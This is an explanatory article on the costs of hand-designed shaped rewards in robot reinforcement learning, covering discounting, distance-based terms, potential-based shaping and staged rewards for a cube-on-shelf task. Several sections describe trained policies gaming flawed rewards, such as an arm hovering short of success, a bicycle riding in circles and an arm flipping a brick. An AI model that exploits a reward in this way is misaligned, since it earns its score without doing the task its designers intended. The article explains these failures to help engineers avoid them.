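# The cost of hand-designed shaped rewards in robot reinforcement learning

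## What a shaped reward is and where its cost arises

Reinforcement learning trains a robot's control program by trial and error. A fixed rule, called the reward function, scores what happens, and a learning algorithm adjusts the program to increase the total score. Somebody has to write the reward function. The simplest version gives a reward only when the robot finishes its task. This often fails, because a robot that starts by moving at random may never finish. Engineers therefore write a function that also rewards partial progress, called a shaped or dense reward. Shaped rewards take labour and computing time to get right, and a badly written one can teach the robot the wrong thing.

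### An arm, a cube and a shelf

Suppose a robot arm must pick up a cube from a table and put it on a shelf. Farama, a non-profit that maintains open-source software for reinforcement learning, has a similar simulated task called *Pick And Place*. In it, an arm with a two-fingered gripper must carry a block to a target point on the table or in the air above it.

The *state* is the situation at a given moment. In Farama's task, the program receives 25 numbers describing it, including the positions of the gripper and block, the block's rotation and how fast everything is moving, plus three coordinates for the target. It then outputs an *action*, which here is four numbers, three to move the gripper a small distance and one to open or close its fingers. This happens 25 times a second. Each attempt, called an *episode*, ends after 50 of these steps, or two seconds, and the simulator then starts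 a new one with the block and target in new random positions.

Training produces a *policy*, the learned rule that maps what the robot senses to what it does. The policy is usually a neural network, and its settings are random at the start, so the arm twitches aimlessly.

After each action the reward function returns a single number, $r_t$ for time step $t$. The algorithm does not try to make the next number as large as possible. It tries to increase the *return*, the sum of rewards over the episode, usually with later rewards discounted:

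$$G = \sum_{t=0}^{n} \gamma^{t} r_t$$

The *discount factor* $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much a delayed reward counts. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 adds about 0.90 to the return if it arrives at step 10 and about 0.67 if it arrives at step 40, so an arm that earns the reward sooner gets a higher return. With $\gamma = 0.5$, the same reward at step 40 adds less than a trillionth, and the arm has almost no incentive to start. The behavior a reward function encourages therefore depends on the discount factor.

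### The task metric and the reward

People judge a robot by how often the cube ends up on the shelf, and perhaps by how fast it got there and whether anything got broken, rather than by the robot's return. Such a measure is called the *task metric*. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) writes it as a function that gives one number to a whole trajectory, the full record of states and actions in an episode. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), which compares automated methods for writing rewards, gives an example in which the arm must lift a cube and hold it at a set height for two seconds. A policy that does this in eight of ten test episodes scores 0.8. The reward in that example is separate from this score and is the sum of one term for reaching the cube, one for lifting it and one for keeping it up.

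The standard textbook advice is that a reward should express what the robot should achieve, not how. For the shelf task, that would mean a reward of 1 when the cube is on the shelf and 0 otherwise. This is a *sparse reward*, one that signals only whether the task has been completed, and it matches the metric about as closely as a reward can. Booth and colleagues observe that engineers seldom use one in practice because it can be so hard to learn from. This difficulty is why engineers keep a reward separate from the metric.

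A learning algorithm improves a policy by comparing the rewards that different behaviours receive. Under a sparse reward, every failed episode receives the same reward, so comparing failures gives it no information. An arm that nearly grasps the cube and an arm that never approaches it both get zero. Suppose random motion succeeds once in 100,000 episodes of two seconds each. The first success would then take, on average, more than two days of continuous movement, and the algorithm needs many successes before it can learn anything reliable. Simulators run faster than real time, but a longer task can easily reduce the chance of success by a larger factor than the simulator's speedup.

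A reward that can change at every step may still fail to guide the robot through part of a task. Farama supplies its task with two rewards. The sparse one is −1 until the block is within 5 cm of the target, then 0. The dense one is the negative of the distance between block and target. That distance stays the same until the block moves, so bringing the gripper from 30 cm away to right beside the block does not change the reward, even though it is real progress.

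robosuite, an open-source simulator for robot manipulation, deals with this in its cube-lifting task, which amounts to the first half of the shelf job. Its shaped reward has a term between 0 and 1 for bringing the gripper near the cube, another 0.25 for a grasp, and 1 more for having the cube in the air. Before a final rescaling, the two versions pay as follows at each time step:

| Situation | Sparse reward | Shaped reward |
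|---|---|---|
| Gripper far from the cube | 0 | close to 0 |
| Gripper right beside the cube | 0 | close to 1 |
| Gripper closed on the cube, cube still on the table | 0 | up to 1.25 |
| Cube lifted | 2.25 | up to 2.25 |

With a shaped reward, two failed episodes can get different scores, and the algorithm learns from that difference. It can learn to approach, then to grasp, then to lift, long before a random policy would have completed the whole sequence by chance.

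The drawback of shaping is that the reward now also reflects the designer's opinions about how the task should be done, and their effects add up in the return over hundreds of steps. In robosuite, an arm that grips the cube but leaves it on the table earns up to 1.25 per step. Lifting the cube earns 2.25 per step, so lifting gives the higher return. If the designer had set the reward for a lifted cube at only 1 per step, the arm would get the highest return by gripping the cube and never lifting it. Potential-based shaping, one kind of added term, provably leaves the best policy unchanged, but Booth and colleagues consider ad hoc shaping likely to change it. The designer always has to balance how easy the reward is to learn from against how accurately it represents the intended task.

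### The design loop

Few people get this trade-off right on the first attempt, so an engineer writes a reward, trains a policy with it, watches what the robot does, revises the reward and repeats the process. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* records a joke name for this procedure, "graduate student descent", after gradient descent, the standard way of training neural networks.

In a paper on rewards for self-driving cars, Knox, Allievi, Banzhaf and colleagues (2023) point out that engineers revising a reward need a separate measure of whether each revision helped. The reward's own totals cannot show this, because the revision changes how they are calculated. If an engineer doubles every term, the return doubles, but the robot may behave exactly as before. The separate measure may be an explicit metric or just the engineer's opinion of a video.

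Park, Margolis and Agrawal (2024), in *Position*, describe the same procedure as two optimisations, one inside the other. In the inner one, the algorithm looks for the policy with the highest return in a version of the task that the engineer has made easier to learn. In the outer one, the engineer tests that policy on the original task and changes the easier version accordingly. If the shaped reward no longer matches the task, a policy can earn a high return in training but will score poorly on the engineer's test, provided that the test measures the right thing.

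The formal statement goes back to Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, who separated the reward that drives an agent's learning from the "fitness" by which a designer (or evolution) judges the outcome. In the notation of *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, the reward design problem is to find

$$R^{*} \in \arg\max_{R \in \mathcal{R}} \; \mathbb{E}\big[F(\mathcal{A}_M(R))\big]$$

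The learning procedure $\mathcal{A}$ uses a candidate reward $R$ from the set $\mathcal{R}$ to train a policy in the environment $M$, and the task metric $F$ scores that policy. Because training involves chance, the same reward may yield a good policy on one run and a poor one on the next, so the definition uses the expectation $\mathbb{E}$ to average over runs. The best reward is the one whose trained policies score highest on average, whether or not it resembles $F$.

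*RDA* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) uses a variant that scores the policy's behaviour by comparing it with an instruction, which may be a sentence or a video. This suits a task such as "put the cube down gently", for which a simulator may have no ready-made success signal.

The formula includes the learning procedure, so a reward is good or bad only for a particular algorithm, its settings and a certain amount of training. Booth and colleagues likewise define a reward function as optimal for a given set of "learning contexts", each of which combines an algorithm, its settings and a task. Someone who copies a reward from a published project but changes the algorithm has, strictly speaking, a new reward design problem.

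The cost arises at the same place, because nobody can work out $F(\mathcal{A}_M(R))$ from the code of $R$ without training the policy. A *training budget* is the amount of training available to a project, measured in environment steps, robot hours or computing time. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* gives an example budget of five rounds of ten candidate rewards, with a million environment steps for each candidate, or 50 million in all. On a physical arm that acts 25 times a second, one candidate would take about 11 hours and the whole search about 23 days without a break, which is one reason engineers do most of this work in simulation. Singh and colleagues could try all 3,240 candidates in one of their searches because their agent moved on a six-by-six grid. At a million steps per candidate, a search of that size on the physical arm would take more than four years.

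### Four kinds of cost

"Reward design is expensive" can mean several different things, and evidence for one of them is not evidence for the others.

Cost may mean *designer time*, the hours an engineer spends choosing terms, setting their weights and watching videos of failed policies. Park and colleagues take the position that this kind of manual work is the main bottleneck in bringing reinforcement learning to new robot tasks. Their claim covers more than the reward, because the same engineer is usually also adjusting what the robot senses, how its actions translate into motor commands, where episodes start and when they end. Time spent "getting the reward to work" often includes time spent on these other adjustments.

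*Training runs spent on rejected rewards* are easier to count, in steps or in computer hours. If the engineer keeps only one of the 50 candidates in the budget above, 49 of the 50 million steps went into policies that nobody will use. The engineer learned from those steps what to change, but somebody still had to pay for the computing time.

Some runs never reach the task, and their success rate stays at zero from the first episode to the last. Such a run uses up its share of the budget like any other failed run but gives the engineer much less information, because the success rate would be zero whether the reward encouraged the wrong behavior, the algorithm had bad settings or the run was too short. Finding the cause takes more of the designer's time and usually more runs.

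A shaped reward can also produce *policies that score well but behave wrongly*. Researchers call it reward hacking when a policy gets high reward through behaviour the designer did not intend. The arm that clutches its cube on the table would be an example. Its success rate shows the problem, since the cube never leaves the table. But an arm that slams the cube onto the shelf hard enough to crack it has both a high reward and a high success rate, so the fault is found only when somebody watches the robot or it breaks something. This cost is the hardest to measure because it depends on what people would have objected to if they had thought of it beforehand.

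Reducing one of the four costs can also raise another. A careful engineer may spend a week on a reward and save 30 training runs, while an automated search saves the engineer's time but needs those runs. A single figure for the cost of a shaped reward therefore doesn't show which of the four rose and which fell.

The effort behind a shaped reward is harder to measure because papers usually print the final reward and leave out earlier attempts. Park and colleagues complain that many papers describe the finished training set-up without a repeatable procedure for arriving at it, and they ask for benchmarks that count all the resources needed to apply reinforcement learning to a robot task. When a paper doesn't explain where its reward came from, Knox and colleagues suspect trial and error, and every research team that described its process to them confirmed this. Of the ten self-driving papers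 they examined closely, only one fully stated its reward function, discount factor, termination conditions and time step. The sample is small and self-driving differs from robot manipulation, but if authors leave out parts of the problem they ended up solving, they are unlikely to have recorded how many rewards they discarded.

Three terms are enough for a cube-lifting reward, but the shelf task needs more. The arm must hold the cube firmly before lifting it, raise it above the shelf's edge before moving it inward, and let go only after the cube is resting on the surface. Each of these intermediate conditions is a *sub-goal*, and each tends to add another term, a weight to balance against the others, and a new point at which training can stall. The order also matters, because an arm that lets go too early has met one of the conditions but failed the task. How do the four costs change as a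 task gains sub-goals and a required order among them?

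## Writing a shaped reward for a single goal

Writing a shaped reward takes half a dozen decisions, even for a task with one goal. The simplest such task in the shelf job is reaching, where the arm only has to bring its gripper to the cube. In *The art of robot reinforcement learning*, Elle Miller (2026) lists lessons from a doctorate on robot manipulation. She recommends checking that a robot can reach towards a point before trying anything harder.

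### Which distance to measure

A reaching reward depends on how far the gripper is from the cube. Most designers use the straight-line distance $d$, which a simulator can supply exactly. They also have to choose which point on the gripper to measure from. If they choose the wrist, the reward is highest when the wrist is pressed against the cube, and the gripper can't grasp the cube from that position.

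Straight-line distance also ignores obstacles. Suppose the cube lies under the shelf and the gripper starts 20 cm directly above it, with the board between them. The gripper must move out, down and back in, but $d$ grows during the first part of that path, so the reward falls. In the short run, the arm does best by pressing down on the board. This is a local optimum, a behaviour that any small change makes worse even though a very different behaviour would be better. Trott, Zheng and colleagues (2019), in *Keeping Your Distance*, report that simple distance-to-goal rewards often fail because of local optima.

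One remedy is to learn the distance from experience. Zhang (2025), in *Towards better dense rewards in Reinforcement Learning Applications*, records which states the robot has passed between and trains a neural network on that record, so that two states count as close only if the robot can easily get from one to the other. This improved two existing algorithms on simulated navigation tasks. Without the shortcuts Zhang proposes, it also roughly doubled the running time.

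### How reward should depend on distance

The simplest function is $-d$. It rewards each centimetre of approach equally, wherever the gripper is, so it is easy to follow from far away. But an arm that stops a centimetre short loses only 0.01 per step, which gives little incentive for precision. The function also has no lower limit, and at long range it can outweigh the other terms in the reward.

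Miller advises converting the distance into a reward between 0 and 1 with an exponential or a hyperbolic tangent:

$$r = e^{-d/\sigma} \qquad \text{or} \qquad r = 1 - \tanh(kd)$$

Both equal 1 at the goal and fall towards 0 with distance. The designer chooses $\sigma$ or $k$ to set how quickly they fall. With $\sigma$ = 5 cm, for example, the exponential drops to 0.37 at 5 cm and to 0.14 at 10 cm. The table shows how much the reward per step rises when the gripper moves one centimetre closer. The formulas use $d$ in metres.

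| Starting distance | $-d$ | Wide exponential, $\sigma$ = 25 cm | Narrow exponential, $\sigma$ = 5 cm | $1-\tanh(10d)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 cm | 0.010 | 0.006 | 0.00001 | 0.00002 |
| 30 cm | 0.010 | 0.012 | 0.0005 | 0.001 |
| 10 cm | 0.010 | 0.027 | 0.030 | 0.045 |
| 2 cm | 0.010 | 0.038 | 0.148 | 0.098 |

At 50 cm the narrow exponential is almost flat. Moving a centimetre closer there adds about 3,000 times less reward than at 10 cm, and a motor-effort penalty of 0.001 per step would outweigh that gain a hundredfold. The best policy would still be to reach the cube, where the reward is close to 1 per step, but an untrained arm gets almost no signal to guide it there, so the reward is in effect sparse. Miller makes the same point about the function's "tail", its low outer part, which has to be wide enough for the robot to detect a slope from where it starts.

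The last column is the function that robosuite uses in its cube-lifting task. Far from the cube it is almost exactly $2e^{-20d}$, twice the narrow exponential. At 20 cm, moving one centimetre closer raises the reward by 0.008, so the function suits an arm that starts about that close. A robot that starts half a metre away will probably learn nothing with it.

Widening the tail makes the reward less steep near the goal. In the table, reducing the distance from 2 cm to 1 cm raises the reward by 0.038 with the wide exponential and 0.148 with the narrow one. A designer can add a wide and a narrow term together, but must then set another weight.

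### Bonuses, penalties and the end of the episode

Designers often add a bonus for success, for instance when the gripper comes within 2 cm of the cube. How large it should be depends on when the episode ends. Suppose that success ends it, that the distance term is the wide exponential and that the arm gets close with 40 steps left. By hovering 3 cm from the cube it earns 0.89 per step, which with a discount factor of 0.99 comes to about 29 over those 40 steps. A success bonus of 10 would therefore teach the arm to stop just short of success. The designer can raise the bonus above 29, or let the episode continue and pay the bonus at every step inside the zone. (Longer tasks have the same problem between their stages.)

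With $-d$ as the reward, the danger is the opposite. Each step now gives a negative reward, so the arm can get a higher return by ending the episode early. Say the gripper starts 50 cm away and moves 2.5 cm per step. It reaches the cube after 20 steps with a total reward of −4.75. If touching the table also ends the episode, and the arm can hit the table within five steps, crashing gives a higher total of about −2.5.

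Adding 1 to every reward removes this incentive. The crash now earns about 2.5 and the successful reach about 15, although the reward for moving a centimetre closer is unchanged. Brad Knox writes in the lecture slides *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems* that adding a constant to every reward is guaranteed to leave the best policies unchanged if all possible trajectories from a given state have the same length. Tasks that end on success or failure don't meet that condition.

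Penalties for failure can also backfire. In two ball-handling tasks, Miller at first subtracted 10 from the reward whenever a robot hand dropped the ball, but later concluded that this can impede learning. Miller recommends ending the episode instead, so that the robot loses the reward it would have earned. By the arithmetic above, this works only if that future reward is positive.

Designers also use penalties to make movement smoother, because a dense reward usually favours arriving as fast as possible. Miller has tried penalties, limits on joint speed and averaging each action with the one before, but has found no robust solution that avoids very careful tuning. Limits and penalties can easily suppress the exploration the robot needs in order to learn.

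Finally, someone has to set the time limit, which Miller recommends making as short as the task permits, such as three seconds instead of ten for picking up an object. At 25 steps per second, a million steps then contain about 13,000 attempts instead of 4,000. The time limit also affects how large the success bonus must be. If the hovering arm has 240 steps left instead of 40, hovering is worth about 81, so a bonus of 40 is no longer large enough.

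### Paying for progress

An arm can hover profitably because the reward pays for being close. Paying for getting closer looks like an obvious improvement, since an arm that stays in one place then earns nothing. Suppose the reward at each step is the distance gained, or zero if the gripper has moved away:

$$r_t = \max(0,\; d_t - d_{t+1})$$

An arm that starts 30 cm away and moves straight to the cube at 2 cm per step collects 0.30, and the episode ends. An arm that moves back and forth for all 50 steps approaches on 25 of them and collects 0.50. Retreats aren't penalised, so the arm can be rewarded repeatedly for covering the same few centimetres. Knox gives a version on a grid, with a reward of 1 for each move towards the goal and 0 for any other. The return is then the number of moves towards the goal, which an agent maximises by never reaching it.

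Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) encountered this problem with a simulated bicycle in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*. Their program had to learn to balance and then to ride to a goal 1,000 metres away. When they rewarded progress towards the goal, the program learned to ride in circles, earning reward on the part of each lap that brought the bicycle closer to the goal.

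Simple arithmetic helps explain why circling is hard to unlearn. Assume the goal is 1,000 metres away and the reward is 1 for each metre of approach, with no penalty for retreat. A bicycle riding straight to the goal earns 1 per metre, for a total of 1,000. Far from the goal, a circling bicycle earns a reward equal to the circle's diameter on each lap, which is $1/\pi$ or about 0.32 per metre ridden, and it can circle indefinitely. Without discounting, its total reward exceeds that of the straight ride after about 3.1 km. With discounting, the straight ride may remain better, but the program still has to discover it. The rate of 0.32 is the same for circles of every size, so a program that learns to turn slightly less sharply gains almost nothing.

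Randløv and Alstrøm eventually got their bicycle to the goal. The same fault can occur even when the reward doesn't depend on distance. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of a soccer player that receives a reward for touching the ball and learns to touch it repeatedly instead of trying to win.

### Potential-based shaping

The natural repair is to charge for retreat as much as the reward pays for approach. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this idea into a theorem. The designer chooses a *potential* $\Phi(s)$, a number for each state that is higher in more promising states. Here it could be $-d$. At every step the robot receives the original reward plus

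$$F(s_t, s_{t+1}) = \gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. Over an episode of $T$ steps, the discounted sum of these additions is

$$\big[\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)\big] + \big[\gamma^2\Phi(s_2) - \gamma\Phi(s_1)\big] + \dots + \big[\gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \gamma^{T-1}\Phi(s_{T-1})\big]$$

Each intermediate state appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the sum telescopes:

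$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t F(s_t, s_{t+1}) = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

The robot can't influence $\Phi(s_0)$, because $s_0$ is its state before it acts. It does influence $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$, which depends on where and when the episode ends. The designer must therefore set $\Phi$ to zero in every state that ends an episode. The added rewards then total $-\Phi(s_0)$ for every trajectory, so they don't change the ranking of policies by return. In a task that never ends, $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ approaches zero as $T$ grows, provided that $\gamma$ is below 1 and $\Phi$ is bounded.

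The same cancellation occurs from any state $s$ along the way. It lowers the value of every action in $s$ by the same amount, $\Phi(s)$, so the best action does not change.

The requirement that $\Phi$ be zero in final states is easy to miss in code. If a designer uses $\Phi = 1 - d$ there too, an arm that crashes into the table 5 cm from the cube keeps $0.95\gamma^T$, nearly as much as the $\gamma^T it would get for reaching the cube at the same moment. Setting $\Phi$ to zero at the end removes this amount in the last step. $\Phi$ must also be zero at the end of episodes that the simulator cuts off at a time limit, unless the learning algorithm estimates the return that would have followed.

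The $\gamma$ in the formula must also be the one the learning algorithm uses, as *Learning to Run with Potential-Based Reward Shaping and Demonstrations from Video Data* (2020) specifies. Leaving it out gives the plain difference $d_t - d_{t+1}$, and these rewards don't cancel over a loop if the algorithm discounts later ones. With a discount factor of 0.99, an arm that approaches for five steps and retreats for five, 2 cm at a time, gains 0.005 per loop, because the later loss counts for slightly less than the earlier gain.

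The arm that gained reward by moving back and forth can instead be given $\Phi = -d$. It starts 30 cm from the cube, so $-\Phi(s_0)$ is 0.30. Its discounted shaping reward totals 0.30 whether it goes straight to the cube, moves back and forth until time runs out, or never moves. Only the original reward can now distinguish these behaviours, so if that reward is given for reaching the cube, reaching the cube is best. Likewise, a bicycle gets the same total shaping reward for circling as for riding to the goal.

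Some algorithms keep a table with an estimated return for each action in each state. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) showed that adding potential-based shaping to such an algorithm has the same effect on its behaviour as starting the table at $\Phi(s)$ and leaving the reward unchanged, as long as the algorithm chooses actions by comparing their values with each other. The potential thus serves as a first guess at how good each state is, and experience can correct it. This fits the advice in Sutton and Barto's standard textbook, which Knox summarises as putting knowledge about good behaviour into the initial policy or the initial value estimates instead of the reward.

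Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that an added term of any other form may make a worse policy optimal unless the designer knows more about the environment. Such a term may still be harmless in a particular task, but the designer needs some other reason to trust it.

### What the designer still has to do

The theorem removes one risk but leaves most of the design work. The designer must still supply $\Phi$, which means deciding, as before, which distance to use and how $\Phi$ should fall off with it.

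The ideal potential $\Phi$ is the optimal value function, which gives the return that the best policy would earn from each state. Klassen (2016) explains in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of slides on the theorem, that this choice makes learning easy. The shaped value of every state is then zero, and the robot can find the best action by looking one step ahead.

Reaching without obstacles is simple enough to show this. Let the original reward be −1 per step until the gripper arrives, with no discounting and a speed of 2 cm per step. The best possible return is −15 from 30 cm away, and $-d/0.02$ from $d$ metres away. If $\Phi$ is set to this best return, a step towards the cube earns −1 + 1 = 0, standing still earns −1 and a step away earns −2. With $\Phi = -d$, the same three moves earn −0.98, −1 and −1.02. The ranking of the moves and the best policy are the same,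 but the differences are 50 times smaller, so errors in the algorithm's estimates can hide them more easily. The designer therefore still has to choose the scale of $\Phi$.

For a task worth training a robot on, nobody knows the optimal value function in advance, since finding it is equivalent to solving the task. The designer has to guess, and a poor guess slows training. When the cube lies under the shelf, a potential based on straight-line distance penalizes the arm for every step of the necessary detour. The theorem guarantees that the arm will recover the lost reward later in the episode, but with limited training it may never get that far. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, a study of walking in humanoid robots, describes earlier work on a two-legged robot in which potential-based rewards sped up learning, but notes that the gain depended strongly on the quality of the reference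 motions behind them.

The guarantee also concerns the best policy, which a neural network trained for a limited time seldom finds. Knox lists among the theorem's often overlooked assumptions that learning uses a table, not a neural network. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the standard proof also does not cover a potential that changes during training. If a designer adjusts $\Phi$ halfway through an episode, the terms on either side of the change no longer cancel. An extension by Devlin and Kudenko (2012) restores the cancellation by using each state's potential at the time the robot visited it. Knox lists this extension among the safe methods.

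Many published robot rewards do not have this form. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* distinguishes potential-based rewards, which the robot receives for increasing $\Phi$, from direct rewards, which equal $\Phi$ at every step. Farama's dense reward and robosuite's reaching term are both direct. A direct reward may suit a task such as holding a cube in the air, where the robot should arrive early and stay, but the theorem's guarantee does not cover it.

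A review of self-driving papers by Knox and colleagues gives a rough count of how often designers use that protection. They found shaping in 13 of the 19 papers and examined eight of those 13 closely. According to Knox's slides, none of the eight used a recognised safe method or separated the shaping from the true reward, and only two acknowledged that they were shaping. Knox and colleagues warn that unsafe shaping can look successful because the policy learns faster, even though the best result it can reach gets worse. Knox recommends first writing an unshaped reward that measures the outcome, then adding any shaping as a separate function and plotting both returns during training. If the shaped return rises while the unshaped one falls, the robot is learning to collect the shaping reward at the expense of the task.

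## Adding sub-goals and a required order

The full shelf task has five stages: reaching the cube, grasping it, lifting it, placing it on the shelf and letting go. Suppose the shelf's surface is 30 cm above the table, the cube is 4 cm wide and the gripper opens to 8 cm. The arm must raise the underside of the cube to 35 cm before moving it inward, or the cube will hit the shelf's front edge.

### One term for each stage

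The obvious approach is to write a term for each stage and add them up:

$$
\begin{aligned}
r_{\text{reach}} &= 1-\tanh(5d_c)\\
r_{\text{grasp}} &= h\\
r_{\text{lift}} &= h\cdot\min(z/0.35,\;1)\\
r_{\text{place}} &= h\cdot u\cdot\big(1-\tanh(5d_g)\big)\\
r_{\text{release}} &= s\cdot\tfrac{1}{2}\big(o+1-\tanh(10v)\big)
\end{aligned}
$$

The reaching term has the same form as before, where $d_c$ is the distance in metres from the fingertips to the cube. In the grasping term, $h$ is 1 while both fingers press on the cube and 0 otherwise.

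The lifting term grows with $z$, the height of the cube's underside in metres, and stops growing at 35 cm. The factor $h$ in front of it is a *stage gate*, a condition in the reward code that switches a term on only after the robot has met an earlier sub-goal. Without this gate, the arm could earn lifting reward by batting the cube into the air.

The placing term depends on $d_g$, the distance from the cube to its spot on the shelf. It has a second gate, $u$, which is 1 when the cube's underside is at 35 cm or higher. Without $u$, the reward would lead the arm to move the cube straight towards its spot and press it against the front edge of the shelf.

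In the release term, $s$ is 1 when the cube is on its spot, $o$ is the gripper's opening as a fraction of its maximum, and $v$ is the cube's speed. The term is highest when the gripper is fully open and the cube is still.

### Terms that conflict

The sum of these five terms fails in two places. Suppose the arm holds the cube 5 cm above its spot. It earns 1 each for reaching, grasping and lifting, and about 0.76 for placing, for a total of 3.76 per step. If it lowers the cube, $z$ drops below 35 cm and $u$ switches the placing term off. With the cube resting on the shelf and the gripper still closed on it, the total is 3.61, so the arm earns more by hovering. The designer can fix this by also setting $u$ to 1 whenever the cube is past the front edge and above the shelf's surface. Resting the cube on the shelf then earns 4.61.

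The arm must now let go of the cube, but doing so sets $h$ to 0, which removes the grasping, lifting and placing terms. The arm still gets 1 for having its fingertips near the cube and gets another 1 for the release, so its reward falls from 4.61 to 2 per step. An arm trained on this reward will put the cube on the shelf and hold on to it until time runs out.

The designer could give the release term a larger weight, but a gripper closed on a 4 cm cube is already half open and already receives three quarters of that term. The weight would have to exceed 11.4 before letting go gave more reward than holding on. The release term would then be much larger than the others, and the designer would have to recalculate its weight after changing any of them.

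A cleaner solution is to stop adding the stages together. Each stage gets its own level, and the reward comes from the lowest row of this table that applies:

| Situation | Reward per step | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Cube on the table, gripper not holding it | $1-\tanh(5d_c)$ | 0 to 1 |
| Gripper holding the cube | $2+\min(z/0.35,\,1)$ | 2 to 3 |
| Gripper holding the cube, and $u=1$ | $4+1-\tanh(5d_g)$ | 4 to 5 |
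| Cube on its spot | $6+\tfrac12\big(o+1-\tanh(10v)\big)$ | 6 to 7 |
| Cube on its spot, still, and free of the gripper | 8 | 8 |

Holding the cube on its spot now earns 6.75, and letting go raises the reward to 8. The design closely follows the source code for *StackCube*, a benchmark task from the open-source simulator ManiSkill. In *StackCube*, an arm must put one cube on top of another and let go. The reward is at most 2 for reaching, 4 to 5 while the arm holds the cube, 6 to 7 once the cube is on the other one, and 8 for success.

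*DrS* (Mu, Liu and Su, 2024), a paper on learning rewards from data, compares the two structures. A reward built only from the current stage's level and progress trained new policies much better than one that summed the progress terms of every stage. The comparison used learned terms on a single family of pick-and-place tasks, so it is only indirect evidence about hand-written rewards.

### Loitering

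The rewards in the table work only if the episode continues after success. If success ended the episode, the arm could earn more by not finishing, as in the reaching task, because it would get 8 only once for finishing but 6.75 at every remaining step if it didn't.

Much smaller rewards cause the same problem. Suppose an arm earns 0.5 per step for hovering over the shelf with the cube. It has 150 steps left, the discount factor is 0.99, and finishing the task ends the episode with a bonus of 10. Hovering until time runs out is worth

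$$\sum_{t=0}^{149} 0.99^{t}\times 0.5 \;=\; 0.5\times\frac{1-0.99^{150}}{1-0.99} \;\approx\; 39$$

so finishing at once, for 10, loses by a wide margin. The best plan is to hover for 149 steps and finish on the last one, which is worth about 41. A policy that cannot tell how much time is left has no way to do this and may never finish.

A bonus above 39 can still be too small if the designer wants the arm to finish promptly. With a bonus of 45, finishing now is better than hovering to the end, but hovering for one more step and then finishing is slightly better still, at 0.5 + 0.99 × 45 = 45.05. The same comparison applies at the next step. The incentive to wait disappears only when the bonus exceeds 0.5/(1 − 0.99) = 50.

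### Stacking bricks in 2017

Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017), in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, gave an early account of designing a staged reward, including some of the attempts that failed. Their simulated arm had to pick up a Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another within 7.5 seconds. It acted 20 times a second, so each episode had 150 steps. They compared four rewards, all paid at every step, and trained ten agents under each condition:

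| Reward | Near the brick | Brick lifted 3 cm | Bricks stacked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse | 0 | 0 | 1 | Learned nothing |
| Grasp | 0 | 0.25 | 1 | Learned to grasp, very slowly |
| Reach and grasp | 0.125 | 0.25 | 1 | Learned to grasp much sooner, but did not stack |
| Full | Up to 0.125, rising with approach | 0.25 to 0.5, rising as the brick nears its place | 1 | Learned to stack |

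The agent solved the task only with the full reward, which was the only one with a term guiding the lifted brick to the other one. Learning took fewer than 10 million steps, and the trained policy stacked the bricks in 95.5% of 1,000 random starts. The learning algorithm is nearly ten years old, and a newer one might solve the task with fewer reward terms.

Popov and colleagues also listed three failures from earlier versions of the reward. In one, the code measured the brick's height at the wrong point, so the arm flipped the brick over, which raised that point without lifting the brick off the table.

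In another, the arm would not stack the brick, because it stopped receiving the grasping reward before it started receiving the stacking reward. This is loitering between two stages. Suppose the current stage earns $a$ per step, the next one earns $b$, and the arm needs $m$ steps without reward to get from one to the other. With plenty of time left, moving on is better only if

$$\gamma^{m}\,b > a$$

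In the final version of the reward, $a$ is at most 0.5 and $b$ is 1. The longest gap the arm could tolerate is 68 steps with a discount factor of 0.99, but only three with 0.8, the value Mu and colleagues used for their ManiSkill tasks.

In the remaining failure, the arm learned to grasp the brick in a way that earned the grasping reward but made stacking impossible. The reward terms for reaching and grasping were working as written.

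The same thing could happen with the cube. An arm that grips it low, with its fingertips almost touching the table, can lift it but can't set it down on the shelf, because the fingers hit the shelf first. The designer might then change the grasping term so that the arm grips higher. Every lift would then begin from a different grip, and what the policy had learned about lifting and placing may no longer apply. Changing the term for an early stage can therefore break a later stage, even if the later stage's own term stays the same.

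The arm also gets less practice at late stages. If it succeeds at each stage half the time, only one episode in 16 reaches the fifth stage. A mistake in the release term may stay hidden until the arm is good at all the earlier stages.

Popov and colleagues reduced this dependence by starting some episodes with the brick already in the gripper. With that change, even the grasp reward produced some agents that could stack, and the full reward worked faster and more reliably. The sparse reward still failed. They then started episodes at random points along the path of a policy that could already do the task, and the sparse reward taught every agent to stack within a million steps. This method requires a trained policy or a human demonstrator, however.

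### Order and memory

A reward function normally depends only on the current state, but whether the robot has followed a required order depends on what happened earlier. In the shelf task, geometry enforces most of the order. The arm can't lift the cube before grasping it, and the gate $u$ uses the cube's current position in place of a record that the cube has cleared the edge.

In other tasks, completing a sub-goal causes no visible change. For example, the arm may have to hold the cube in front of a barcode scanner before shelving it. A scanned cube looks exactly like an unscanned one, so the reward function needs a stored flag that changes from 0 to 1 when the scan is complete.

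The policy needs the flag too. When the robot is halfway between the scanner and the shelf, it should move towards the scanner if the cube is unscanned and towards the shelf if it is scanned. A policy that receives only the current positions and speeds gets the same input in both cases, so it can't choose correctly. Without the flag, the learning algorithm also receives inconsistent rewards, because the same input and action sometimes earn a reward and sometimes don't.

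The memory needed depends on how strict the order is. Five sub-goals in a fixed order need a counter with six values, from zero to five completed. If the robot may complete them in any order, there are $2^5 = 32$ combinations of completed sub-goals to distinguish.

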